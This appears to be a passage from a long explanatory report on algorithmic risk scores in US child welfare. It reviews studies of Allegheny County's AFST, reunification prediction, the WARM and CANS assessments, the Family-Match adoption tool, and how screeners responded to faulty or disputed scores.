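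Workers in Allegheny County did this without setting out to correct for race. They considered the whole referral and discounted things they thought the score exaggerated. Some paid less attention to a high score if they believed it mainly reflected a family's poverty or its past contact with public services. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the researchers, describes a worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker thought a prison term from a decade earlier had no bearing on the family's present situation, although the "ever in" jail predictor counts jail time however long ago it was.

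The county has never screened calls in the way the 20-point figure assumes, because staff using the AFST have always made the final decision. The figure also comes from the tool's first version, which predicted both new referrals and removals and showed the higher score. If callers report Black families more readily, a model that predicts referrals will tend to widen the gap. Later versions stopped predicting referrals. The researchers' public statements have been less favourable to the tool than their paper. In an Associated Press story carried by Medical Xpress (2022), Logan Stapleton, one of the two lead authors, said of the AFST, "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families."

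Neither result will necessarily hold elsewhere. Allegheny County investigates its highest-scoring referrals by default, and about half of its referrals involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that a tool that shows a score without such a default may affect inequality differently. They cite a randomized trial elsewhere in which access to a score also reduced racial disparities, mainly among low-risk children, but only 4% of the children in that agency's caseload were Black. A county that adopts a model would need to count its own false alarms and missed children by race, and by disability and income where it has the records, before and after staff start using the scores.

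## How do risk scores mislead decisions on placement and reunification?

A false alarm at the hotline usually leads to an investigation of the family. Later in a case, a wrong prediction can keep a family apart for months or send a child back to a dangerous home. There is less evidence on these later decisions than on hotline screening, and much of it concerns forms that people fill in rather than models that run on old records.

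### What each error costs

After an investigation, the agency and the court may have to decide whether to remove the child, where the child should live, whether the child can go home, and when to close the case. A wrong prediction does different harm in each of these decisions.

| Decision | If the prediction is too high | If the prediction is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the child | A child loses a safe home | A child stays in danger |
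| Choosing a placement | A child takes a scarce specialist place without needing it | Carers can't cope, and the child has to move again |
| Returning the child | A child who could safely go home stays in care | A child goes back to danger |
| Closing the case | A family stays under supervision for no good reason | Help and visits stop while the danger remains |

A wrongly high risk score that delays a child's return home can lead to permanent separation, because federal law generally requires a state to seek to end parental rights after a child has spent 15 months in foster care. If a child could have gone home after ten months, but the court waits another six because of a high score, the family passes that limit.

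An agency can't reuse its hotline cutoff for placement and reunification decisions. Allegheny County's cutoff of 18, for example, reflects a trade-off between investigating families unnecessarily and overlooking children in danger. The county didn't choose it by weighing months of separation against the risk of renewed abuse.

### Why a hotline score does not fit later decisions

The later versions of the AFST predict whether a child will be removed from home. When a judge is deciding whether to return a child from foster care, that removal has already happened. The judge needs to know how likely the child is to suffer new harm after going home, which the AFST's developers did not train it to predict.

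The score also dates from the day of the call. Suppose a child scores 19 in January and enters foster care in February. By November, the mother has finished drug treatment and left a violent partner, but the January score reflects neither change. If the county ran the model again, the file would also contain the investigation and the removal, so the new score might well be higher even though the home is safer.

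A low score can mislead a judge in the other direction. The child with the belt mark might have a score of 3 because the family was new to the agency and the database held almost nothing about them. If an investigator then found old fractures and a judge ordered removal, the 3 would still be on file when the court considered a return, even though the fractures are much better evidence.

Using a score twice can make weak evidence look strong. A score of 19 based partly on old jail and benefits records may prompt an investigation. If the agency's lawyer later cites the score as a separate reason to keep the child in care, those records count against the family twice.

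A hotline score is little help in choosing a placement. It estimates risk in the parents' home and gives no information about whether a particular foster carer can manage a child's asthma or also take in the child's sister. An agency that wants a prediction for a later decision needs a model built for that decision, and a model for reunification is especially hard to test.

### Why reunification models are hard to test

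Researchers have built models for several later decisions. *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* (Trail, 2024) lists some that predict whether children in care will find a permanent home, whether a reunification will last, and which placement will be most stable.

To test a model of reunification, researchers need to know what happened after children went home. They can observe a return to foster care, or renewed abuse at home, only for the children whom a judge sent home. This is another case of the selective-labels problem.

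Suppose a model scores 1,000 children in foster care and flags 300 as too risky to return. The judges don't see the flags and send 600 of the 1,000 children home.

| | Children | Abused again at home |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, sent home | 100 | 30 |
| Not flagged, sent home | 500 | 50 |
| Flagged, stayed in care | 200 | Unknown |
| Not flagged, stayed in care | 200 | Unknown |

Among the children who went home, 30% of the flagged ones and 10% of the others suffered new abuse. This difference suggests the model is useful, but it doesn't show how many flags were right, because 200 of the 300 flagged children never went home. If the judges kept back the children in most danger, perhaps 120 of those 200 would have suffered new abuse at home, and half of all the flags would be right (150 out of 300). If the judges kept them in care mainly because their parents had no housing or were still waiting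 for a therapist, the number might be only 20, and one flag in six would be right (50 out of 300). The records are consistent with any precision (the share of flags that are right) from 10%, if none of the 200 would have suffered new abuse, to 77%, if all of them would have.

The gap grows once the agency acts on the model. If judges keep every flagged child in care, the agency can never find out which flags were false alarms. It will still find out about many of the children it wrongly sent home, because some of them will come back injured. An agency that sees only those mistakes will tend to become more cautious, and more children who could have gone home safely will stay in care.

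Comparing judges could partly show how children kept in care would have fared at home. Suppose a court assigns similar cases to judges in rotation, and one judge sends 80% of children home while another sends 60%. The outcomes of the first judge's cases give some idea of what would have happened if the second judge had sent more children home, but they give no information about children whom both judges would keep in care.

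The outcomes researchers can see are also imperfect. A return to care, for example, is itself a decision by the agency and the court. A caseworker who visits every week after a reunification will notice problems that might go unseen in a closed case.

In a field test, staff would see the model's scores for some real decisions but not others, and researchers would then follow the children long enough to count new abuse and time spent in care. Trail does not report such a test of a reunification model, and neither does *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024). Showing that a model makes returns safer requires a field test, because accuracy on past cases is not enough evidence.

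### Predicting reunification for 277 families

Moon and colleagues checked whether the information an agency collects could predict which families would be reunited. They studied 277 families discharged from a reunification programme in a Midwestern state between November 2018 and March 2022.

The outcome was the case's status at discharge. The researchers counted a family as "reunified" if the child went back to a birth parent, and as "not reunified" if the case ended in adoption, guardianship or independent living. They also counted a family as "not reunified" if staff were still pursuing both reunification and another permanent home. More than 80% of the families were reunified.

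The researchers tried three kinds of information, alone and in combination. The first was the Adult Adolescent Parenting Inventory, in which parents rate their own attitudes to raising children. The second was the North Carolina family assessment, in which caseworkers rate matters such as the home, the parents' abilities and the family's readiness for reunification. Where possible, parents and caseworkers gave these ratings at the start and end of the programme. The third was the caseworkers' notes, which a topic model had reduced to 19 themes.

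They set aside 30% of the families for testing and fitted 14 models to the rest. The published rates imply these results for the best model of each kind:

| Information used | Non-reunified families identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' ratings | 1 of 6 | 86.4% |
| Caseworkers' ratings | 1 of 11 | 80.6% |
| Themes in case notes | 5 of 14 | 70.2% |

Moon and colleagues treat reunification as the positive outcome, so they call the share in the middle column the true negative rate. It was 16.7% for the model based on the parents' ratings. That model's overall accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because 38 of the 44 test families were reunified and a rule that predicted reunification for everyone would have been right 86.4% of the time. Five of the 14 models predicted reunification for every family.

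The model based on case notes identified more of the families who stayed apart, but it also wrongly predicted that 16 of the 70 reunified families would stay apart. Adding the ratings to the notes did not improve the predictions.

The poor results are partly due to small numbers. The test included only six non-reunified families, so one more correct prediction would have doubled the rate of 16.7%. Still, the study gives no reason to trust these ratings as a guide to reunification, even though the data included scores taken just before discharge. Moon and colleagues suggest one explanation, which is that both parents and caseworkers have reasons to give favourable ratings, since parents want their children back and the programme's caseworkers are there to reunite families.

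The outcome is a bigger limitation because it records only what the court and the agency decided, not whether the child was safe afterwards. A child who went home and suffered a serious injury a month later would still count as a reunification. Even a perfect model of this outcome could only have helped a caseworker predict what the court was likely to do.

Moon and colleagues conclude that researchers should move away from using such assessments for prediction. They extend their criticism to the AFST, but they did not test a model built on administrative records, so their results can't show how well that kind of model would predict reunification.

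### When a rating measures cooperation

In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) found a different problem in the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a form on which investigators rate a family's risks. More than 30 states have adopted WARM, and developers have since reused parts of it in more complex algorithms.

Saxena and colleagues used data on 2,000 cases from Washington State. They could compare the caseworkers' notes with the ratings on the form because an earlier team had coded the notes for each case. The ratings run from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk). A rating of 3 or more led to an investigation with face-to-face interviews, while a lower one led to a review that did not require anyone to meet the child.

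The form and the notes often disagreed. When the notes described an unsafe home, the form showed "no risk" in 31.5% of cases. The figure was 27.2% for economic hardship and 25% for medical evidence of sexual abuse. Conversely, when the notes indicated no risk from a child's inability to protect themselves, the form showed at least a moderate risk in 45.4% of cases.

Saxena and colleagues warn that these figures are not error rates, because the same caseworker wrote the notes and filled in the form. A caseworker may rate sexual abuse as high risk on the form because it happened, then write in the notes that the other parent has acted to protect the child and the danger has passed. A court deciding whether to return the child needs to know about that protection, but a model fitted only to the form would have just the high rating.

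The researchers also fitted a model to see which ratings best predicted the overall risk rating. The parent's cooperation with the agency had the largest odds ratio. Each extra point for poor cooperation multiplied the odds of a higher overall risk rating by 1.52. Parents rated poorly for cooperation also tended to be rated poorly for parenting skills, nurturing and protecting the child. These ratings could all reflect real problems in the same families, or a caseworker's bad impression of a parent could have affected every rating.

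The model predicted a rating, not later abuse, so it doesn't show whether uncooperative parents are more dangerous, but it does show how a dispute with a caseworker could become part of a risk score. This matters most for reunification, because by then the agency has months of records on who attended classes and returned calls. A parent who argues with the caseworker may still have a safe home. Cooperation can also mislead staff, as in Tsu, where they trusted a mother partly because of her cooperative manner and her daughter died.

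Staff also used WARM for the wrong decision. Its designers meant it to estimate the chance of future abuse, but according to Saxena and colleagues, caseworkers were concerned only with whether abuse had taken place and whether the child was in immediate danger.

### How lawyers responded to a score

In the United States, a judge has the final say on removal and reunification, whatever a caseworker recommends. In his 2024 study, Trail wrote that no court or lawyer had yet used a child welfare model in a case. He therefore used an online survey about two invented children to test what effect a score might have.

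Trail recruited lawyers, judges and law students with experience of child welfare or juvenile law between August 2022 and July 2023. The paper reports 255 completed responses in one place and 251 in another, and the main analysis uses 231. Only 10 participants were judges and 13 were law students. Most of the others were practising lawyers, including some who represented child protection agencies and some who worked for children's court advocates.

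Every participant read about Jonas, a 10-year-old whose mother may have neglected him and his medical needs, and then about Carlos, a 5-year-old who may also have been neglected. Trail adapted both stories from disputed cases in Texas. Participants took the role of the judge and rated, on a six-point scale, how likely they were to take the child into state custody, place him in a foster home or leave him with his mother.

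They then saw a low, medium or high risk score, chosen at random, and answered the same questions again. Trail modelled the imaginary tool on the AFST. The medium score was 10. Each number appeared with the word "low", "medium" or "high" to prevent misreading. The survey also described the tool as 90% accurate.

The table shows how many points the medium and high scores moved the second answers on the six-point scale, compared with the low score.

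| Decision | Jonas, medium | Jonas, high | Carlos, medium | Carlos, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take into state custody | +0.29 | +0.61 | +0.37 | +0.79 |
| Place in a foster home | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.35 | +0.78 |
| Leave with his mother | −0.31 | −0.88 | −0.31 | −0.78 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the effect of the medium score on placing Jonas in a foster home. (The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures, with the same pattern.) Participants were less willing to remove the child after seeing a low score than after seeing a high one. But nobody answered the second set of questions without a score, so the table can't show how much of the gap came from low scores reassuring participants and how much from high scores alarming them.

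A shift of less than one point out of six is modest, and participants' first answers still best predicted their second ones. In a close case, however, a shift of that size could change the decision. Participants' confidence in their answers barely changed, so they didn't seem to think the score had settled the matter.

The medium score's effect is the most troubling. In the survey, a score of 10 labeled "medium" made lawyers more willing to take Jonas from his mother than a low score did. If the survey's imaginary scale ran from 1 to 20, as the AFST's does, Allegheny County would give a 10 its low-risk label for an only child of Jonas's age.

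The results don't show that the lawyers were wrong to change their minds. Someone who believes a tool is 90% accurate has good reason to pay attention to it, and neither child had a true outcome to check the answers against. Trail acknowledges that none of the models he discusses is that accurate. He cites an AUC of 70% to 80% for the AFST, but AUC is a different measure from accuracy. Lawyers might pay less attention to a score if they knew how often its flags were false alarms.

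The survey also differed from a court hearing because participants heard no witnesses, no opposing lawyer challenged the score, and their answers did not affect a real family. Repeating the questions right after showing a score may itself have encouraged people to change their answers. About a third of the responses came from Florida and Texas, where Trail had worked as a foster care lawyer. Only ten judges took part, too few to show how judges in general would respond.

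Neither story was about returning a child from care. Trail suggests that an early score could influence a later decision on reunification because people tend to stay close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. He cites evidence of anchoring among judges in other kinds of cases, but the idea is untested for reunification.

Allegheny County's solution is to keep the score out of court, and a lawyer there told Trail that courts and attorneys had been discouraged from asking about it. Trail disagrees, arguing that a score that leads to an investigation is evidence like any other and that lawyers have a professional duty to ask for it and examine it. But his results support the county's worry that a judge who sees the score will be swayed by it. Both aims can be met if a parent's lawyer can examine how the score led to the investigation and the court does not treat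 the score as evidence of danger in the home today.

### Levels of care and foster parents' pay

Some tools affect where a child lives after removal. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) examines one such tool at a Midwestern agency that served about 1,300 children. Between August 2019 and March 2020, a researcher observed 55 meetings there and interviewed 20 staff.

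The tool uses the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), which is not a predictive risk model. A caseworker rates a child's needs within 30 days of the child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months. The designers intended the ratings to help staff plan services. The state also used them to recommend a level of foster care and to set foster parents' pay, which was higher for children with greater needs.

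Linking the ratings to pay gave people a reason to change them. When foster parents thought the payment rate was too low, caseworkers raised the child's scores until the software produced a higher rate. One supervisor said that staff were "kind of pressured into scoring children higher". Half of those interviewed said that new caseworkers learned how to do this from colleagues.

The caseworkers acted from an understandable fear that foster parents who felt underpaid would give the child up. Under the payment rule, foster parents who took a child to therapy could also have their pay cut at the next assessment if the child's behaviour improved. Caseworkers were supposed to interview teachers and others who knew the child, but with high caseloads they often spoke only to the foster parents, whose pay depended on the answers.

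The interviews can't show how many scores staff raised or by how much, and another state might not have the same payment rule. But if a judge or a new model later uses an inflated score without correcting it, the child will seem harder to look after than they are. That could make a return to the parents look less realistic, or send the child to a specialist home that another child needs more.

An accurate score would not always have led to the right placement either. Half of those interviewed said the agency could seldom provide the level of care that CANS recommended because it had too few suitable foster homes. Still, 12 of the 20 staff said the first assessment was the most useful, since it gave them a starting point for understanding the child's needs.

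The agency had learned from the experience. It also had its own tool, which a team used to discuss seven aspects of how a child and carer were coping with trauma. The agency's leaders resisted combining the seven ratings because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate a single score.

### Matching children with adoptive families

When a court has ended the parents' rights and no relative or foster carer can adopt the child, the agency has to find a new family. Family-Match, an algorithm from the nonprofit Adoption-Share, recommends families for these children. Two researchers who had worked on the dating site eHarmony helped develop it. According to the Associated Press, it scores children and families on more than 250 sensitive pieces of information. Its founder, Thea Ramirez, says it can predict which adoptive families will stay together.

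The news agency's investigation, carried by the Taipei Times (2023), found that Family-Match had produced limited results. Virginia and Georgia dropped the tool after trials that produced only one or two adoptions a year, though Georgia later signed up again at no charge. Tennessee ended its pilot before launch because of technical problems. Social workers in three states said the tool often led them to families who were unwilling to adopt the child, but some agencies in Florida said it had helped them reach more prospective parents.

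These reports show that the tool disappointed many of its users, but we can't tell from the number of adoptions whether its predictions were wrong, because a family can turn down a good match and some of the children were among the hardest to place.

Family-Match claims a 60% improvement in placement stability over the national average. The two former eHarmony researchers produced the analysis behind that figure, so it is not independent. On its website, the company also cites an academic study as evidence that adoptions of the "hardest to place" children rose by nearly 25%.

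The 2026 revision of that study, *Search and Matching for Adoption from Foster Care* (Dierks, Olberg and colleagues, 2021), has more favourable results. It follows more than 300 children at a Florida agency that changed its method of finding families in 2018. Agencies usually announce a child to many registered families and wait for replies, so one child may get hundreds of enquiries and another almost none. Under the Florida agency's new method, caseworkers used a technology platform to pick out suitable families and contact them directly.

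The researchers used records on nearly 10,000 children across Florida to estimate how many of the agency's children would have been adopted within three years under the usual methods, given their demographics and disabilities. The actual number was 44.9% higher. Statewide, 49% of such children were adopted within three years of the end of their parents' rights. If the estimated rate for the agency's children were also 49%, a 44.9% increase would mean about 71 adoptions for every 100 children instead of 49.

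This is the best evidence in favour of a placement tool, but Dierks and colleagues do not credit the search method alone, because the agency may have differed from others in other ways. Extra effort by staff can also raise adoption rates without an algorithm. Dierks and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 1,000 children in which those with a skilled recruiter were 1.7 times as likely to have an adoptive placement.

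The study also doesn't test the prediction that Ramirez advertises, because it measures whether and how soon children were adopted, not whether the new families stayed together. Even a longer follow-up would have the same problem as a test of reunification, since nobody can see how a child would have fared with a family that the caseworker never contacted.

Indiana is using a federal grant to build an algorithm that matches foster children with families, while its pool of foster homes is shrinking, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). If no suitable home has room, even the algorithm's best match may be a poor one.

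## Do caseworkers notice when a score is wrong?

Agencies that use risk scores leave the screening decision to people, partly so that they can catch the model's mistakes. This works only if workers can tell wrong scores from correct ones. The best evidence on whether they can comes from Allegheny County, where hotline screeners unknowingly received some wrong scores for about two and a half years because of a software fault.

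### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means following a tool even when available information shows that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide it into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the worker fails to act because the tool raised no alarm. For example, a screener might see a score of 3, skim the file and close the referral, even though the file mentions a recent broken arm. In an error of commission, the worker acts on a false alarm. For example, a screener might send an investigator because the score is 19, even though the father whose record raised it is in prison and has no contact with the child.

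Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, means disregarding a tool even where it would help, typically after seeing it make a mistake. A screener who remembers a score of 20 for a family that turned out to be fine may start ignoring high scores, including useful ones.

Research in other fields suggests what leads people to rely on a tool too much or too little. Complex tasks and time pressure increase automation bias, and having to answer for one's decisions reduces it. People rely less on a tool after watching it repeat a mistake, and more if they have some control over its output. Most studies of automation bias involve tasks whose answer someone could check at the time, such as diagnosing a fault in an aircraft, while most studies of algorithm aversion involve forecasting what people will do. Hotline screeners do both kinds of task, so neither body of research settles which tendency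 to expect.

### The fault in the AFST

Each time a screener runs the AFST, the software fetches the family's details from county databases. After the launch in August 2016, some of these queries wrongly returned zero. A family with four earlier referrals could therefore be scored as if it had none. False zeros usually lower a score, as they did for the invented family that had just moved to the county, but they can also raise it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019.

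De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score each screener saw with the score that the correct inputs would have produced. In most cases, the two scores were equal or close. In Cheng and Chouldechova's data, the scores shown were about one point too low on average. A few mismatches arose because details such as the identity of the alleged perpetrator changed after the call.

The version of the AFST then in use marked a referral as a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's score for removal was 18 or more. A screener could still close such a referral with a supervisor's approval. The fault could therefore leave this label off some referrals that should have had it and wrongly add it to others.

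The researchers studied screening decisions made before the launch, from January 2015 to July 2016, and after it, from August 2016 to December 2017. They excluded referrals that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that concerned families already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals.

The AFST influenced which referrals screeners chose for investigation. Among referrals whose intended score called for a mandatory screen-in, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the launch. The hotline investigated about 45% of all referrals both before and after, probably because it had a limited number of investigators.

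The next question was what they did when the score was wrong.

| Referrals after the launch | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All those shown as mandatory screen-ins | 66% |
| Those wrongly shown as mandatory screen-ins | 57% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, intended score higher | Almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, intended score the same or lower | About 30% |

In the last two rows, screeners were about twice as likely to investigate a family whose score was too low as other families with similar scores on the screen, so they were not following the number alone. Among referrals that should have been mandatory screen-ins, the size of the error made almost no difference. Screeners investigated these families about as often when the removal score was more than 12 points too low as when the label appeared correctly.

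The results of the investigations support the screeners' choices. Among investigated referrals where the screener saw a score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Opening a case is the agency's own decision, but a caseworker makes it after visiting the family, so it provides some check on the screener's judgement.

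Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. Outside the highest range of scores, they investigated families with overestimated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They overrode 43% of the false mandatory labels, and the other 57% led to investigations. Not all of those investigations were errors of commission, because a family can need an investigation even if its removal score is only 15.

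There are several possible reasons for the difference. A low score, such as 6, looks odd beside a file that lists five earlier referrals, but a score that is too high may not contradict the file so obviously. Cheng and Chouldechova add that staff may care more about not missing a child than about avoiding an unnecessary investigation. The county's rules also made high scores harder to correct than low ones, because staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a referral with a mandatory label but not to investigate one with a low score.

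### Did the screeners notice the errors?

Screeners could still look up the correct records in the county's data system, because the fault affected the figures that went into the score, not the system itself. They had also heard the caller's account, and many had learned to screen referrals before the AFST existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped.

The AFST did not show the values behind its score. If the screen had listed "earlier referrals: 0" for a family with four, a screener might have noticed the error, but might also have trusted the list and not checked the records.

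Screeners' decisions followed the correct records more closely than the faulty scores, which is what matters for the child, but the study can't show whether screeners spotted the errors or just paid little attention to the scores. Suppose two families both have a score of 12. The first score is correct, but the second should be 19 and is too low because false zeros replaced the family's history. A screener who reads both files will be more worried about the second family, even without looking at either score.

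Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova tried to make a fairer comparison in a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using a regression that accounted for the intended score, allegation type, month and individual screener. A false mandatory label roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, though this estimate is very uncertain. When the software failed to show a label that should have appeared, the odds fell by about 20%. The researchers describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias where screening out needed a supervisor's approval, and conclude that screeners mostly overrode the errors appropriately.

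The same regression gives reason for caution about the main result. Families with underestimated scores had about 1.7 times the odds of investigation of families with the same intended score and no error. If screeners had only been correcting the error, the odds would have been equal. As Fogliato and colleagues stress, the fault did not affect families at random, so it may have been more common among families that worried screeners for other reasons. An investigation could also have added facts to a family's file that raised the recalculated score, making the original score look too low.

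The second paper covers 12,680 referrals before the launch and 10,946 after it, about twice the first paper's total for the same months. Its screen-in rates are also higher, at 63% before the launch and 57% after. The percentages evidently depend on which referrals the researchers include, but both papers find that screeners compensated for scores that were too low.

In these studies, a score is "wrong" if it differs from the one the AFST should have shown, even if it reflects the child's actual risk better. For example, if a family's intended score of 17 was high only because of an old jail record, and the fault reduced it to 9, the faulty score may have been the better guide. The studies therefore test whether workers can compensate for a data error when they can see the correct data, but not whether they can recognise a correctly calculated score that is misleading because the father has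 stopped drinking or the family's history is in another state.

### Experienced and newer screeners

One might expect a screener who had worked without the AFST to be better at spotting its mistakes. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with referrals from December 2016 to July 2018, for which they had both the shown and the intended scores. They divided the county's 76 screeners into three groups:

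- **Senior:** 11 people who had handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and 300 after it.
- **Junior:** 16 people who had started after the launch and handled at least 300 referrals.
- **Temporary:** the other 49, who handled about a quarter of the referrals.

The researchers compared referrals with the same displayed score and similar allegations, families and callers. Among referrals without a mandatory label, those whose displayed score was too low were more likely to be investigated, by 13.8 percentage points with senior screeners, 14.8 with junior ones and 14.0 with temporary ones. The differences between the three groups are so small that they could easily be due to chance.

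Experience may have helped with false alarms. Referrals with a mandatory label and an overestimated score were about 5 percentage points less likely to be investigated if a senior screener had handled them, and the other groups showed no such drop. Senior staff may have been better at persuading a supervisor to close the referral. But only 1,494 referrals had the label, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

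Senior screeners' decisions followed the score less closely than junior screeners' did. Among otherwise similar referrals, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones. From 1 to 20, the full range of the score, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones. Senior screeners also investigated more referrals at every score, although supervisors said they sometimes gave these screeners more complex cases.

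This does not prove that newer staff suffer from automation bias. Cheng and Chouldechova measured how decisions varied with the score, not whether the decisions were good, and a junior screener who follows an accurate score more closely may decide better. The newer screeners also compensated for low scores just as well as their senior colleagues did. But they shared an office with people who remembered working without the tool, so the study can't show how they would manage in an agency where nobody remembers that.

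### What Allegheny County's workers knew

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, when the AFST had been in use for about five years. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool. They also watched two of the supervisors make 14 decisions. The county had already fixed the fault, so the researchers could not watch anyone compensate for it, but they could see how workers handled scores they disagreed with.

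Workers relied heavily on details the model did not have. In one case, a screener thought a score was high mainly because the calculation included the child's father. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff found no other immediate danger, so they overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, and staff screened the referral in.

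Workers also considered why people were calling. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and each report adds to the history that the model counts. Workers called these "retaliation reports" and tried to judge from the conversation whether the child was in any danger. That judgement can be wrong, since a parent with a grudge may still be telling the truth.

Since 2018, the AFST has included the broad type of allegation, such as neglect or substance abuse by a caregiver. A screener can choose a category but can't enter the details that distinguish a dangerous family conflict from an ordinary one.

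Some workers also objected to what the tool predicts, which is the chance that a child will be removed within two years. They saw their job as deciding whether the child was safe now, and the prediction did not seem very relevant to that. One screener pointed out that the risk of removal "is inherently going to be increased by our involvement", since only the agency can seek a removal. Others thought a longer-term prediction could add to their own view, but did not know how to combine the two.

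### How they guessed at the model's workings

Most of the workers knew very little about how the AFST produced its scores. The county had deliberately told them little because it feared they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. To work it out for themselves, screeners guessed the score before running the tool, discussed surprising results with colleagues, and sometimes ran the tool again with a family member left out to see what changed.

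Screeners correctly believed that earlier referrals and younger children raised the score, and that adding parents or alleged perpetrators could raise it. But few could have guessed that the number of children had a negative weight in the equation. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect, then saw the score rise after new ones were added to an existing referral. A worker who thinks the score ignores allegations might count them twice, once in the score and once in their own judgement.

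A supervisor described running the tool repeatedly on the same case and seeing the score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Experiences like this led some workers to think the AFST was unreliable. This distrust is the closest example of algorithm aversion in the interviews, though it may be reasonable to distrust a tool that gives different scores for the same inputs.

Workers formed theories about the model and acted on them even though the county withheld the details. One said they avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering a report if they thought this would raise the score unfairly. The county's policy thus failed to stop some of the behaviour it was meant to prevent, and it left staff less able to judge when to trust a score.

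### Pressure not to override

Workers who think a score is wrong may still go along with it. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed several workers who felt pressure not to disagree with the AFST too often. A supervisor explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but some believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in certain months.

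Staff who overrode a score also had to write out their reasons, a step the AFST's designers had added to make people reflect. The workers found it tedious and doubted anyone used what they wrote. When they did get a reply, it often explained why the score had been right, and some stopped sending comments. The workers believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before.

One supervisor also faced pressure from caseworkers, who complained about having to investigate high-scoring referrals that didn't seem to need it. The supervisor found this awkward because caseworkers do not see the score that prompted the decision to investigate. The supervisor screened out one referral with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers.

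A worker who spots a mistake and complies anyway does not have automation bias, but the decision looks the same in the county's data. A screener or supervisor may have noticed some of the false mandatory labels that led to an investigation and let them stand. Teaching workers to spot errors would not prevent such cases, so they would need a different remedy.

Workers' accounts of how the score influences them are not fully reliable. Several said it never changed their decisions, but one of them then changed a recommendation from screen-out to screen-in after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," the screener said, although the score was not high enough to trigger the mandatory label.

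Others said the score helped when they were undecided. One thought it could correct for personal bias, for example when a dirty house bothers a caseworker but may not endanger the child. Another followed it more when in a hurry, which fits the finding from other fields that time pressure increases reliance on a tool. These caseworkers found scores of about 10 to 14 the least useful and generally disregarded them.

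### The Douglas County transcripts

Interviews depend on what workers remember and are willing to admit. Eiermann and colleagues used a more direct source: video of RED team meetings recorded soon after Douglas County introduced the DCDA. They obtained usable recordings of 41 meetings, covering 207 referrals. The county was assigning access to the score at random for a trial, so only some of these referrals went to teams that could see it. Those teams discussed each referral and reached a view before looking at the score.

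How caseworkers responded to the score depended on whether it agreed with them. If it did, they noted the agreement and moved on. "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite," one caseworker said, "you're good." The researchers found no instance of a team questioning a score that matched its own view.

Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but found middling scores useless for deciding whether to investigate a referral or close it. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The placement rates on the screen could have helped the teams interpret a 12, but they discussed only the score.

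Caseworkers often had a score in mind before they looked, and they expected families with long histories to score high. When the actual score contradicted their view of a referral, they usually explained it away.

Some of the explanations were sound. In one case, a child had been injured in a fight with their mother. A caseworker said the team would investigate whatever the score, and that without the family's past records the score would probably have been 1. This fairly described a limitation of the DCDA, which does not use the current report. In another case, a team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight.

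Other explanations were guesses. Teams suspected that the DCDA gave too much weight to alcohol, but they had no way to check. They also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records. The teams could see those records and seem to have assumed that the model included them.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score changed the final decision. In the first, a team had planned to screen out an unclear report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, one member urged the others to take more seriously the possibility that the child's cuts were not from scratching. The second referral alleged sexual abuse, and the team had planned to close it because another referral about the child was already open. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable with closing it, and the team alerted the colleagues handling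 the open referral and proposed combining the two. In both cases, the score led the team to reconsider evidence it already had and become more cautious.

The researchers also tested whether referrals with higher scores were more likely to be screened in, and found no significant association, but the test was too small to rule one out. Within its margin of error, the odds of a screen-in at a score of 15 could be anywhere from well under half to almost twice the odds at a score of 5.

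The recordings come from one county soon after it began using one tool, and the county has since updated the DCDA. The caseworkers knew that researchers were observing them, but not what the researchers were looking for. They showed no general hostility to the tool. They opened the score as instructed and discussed it, so "algorithm aversion" describes their behaviour poorly. They discounted particular scores, mainly those that differed from their own judgement.

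### Is that error-spotting or a failure to learn?

A caseworker who dismisses a score of 19 may have caught a mistake or ignored a useful warning. The caseworker's reason can help show which. "The father is in jail and never sees her" is a checkable fact about this family, and it bears directly on why the score is high. "The tool puts too much weight on history" could be said of almost any high score, so accepting it as sufficient reason would let caseworkers dismiss almost all of them.

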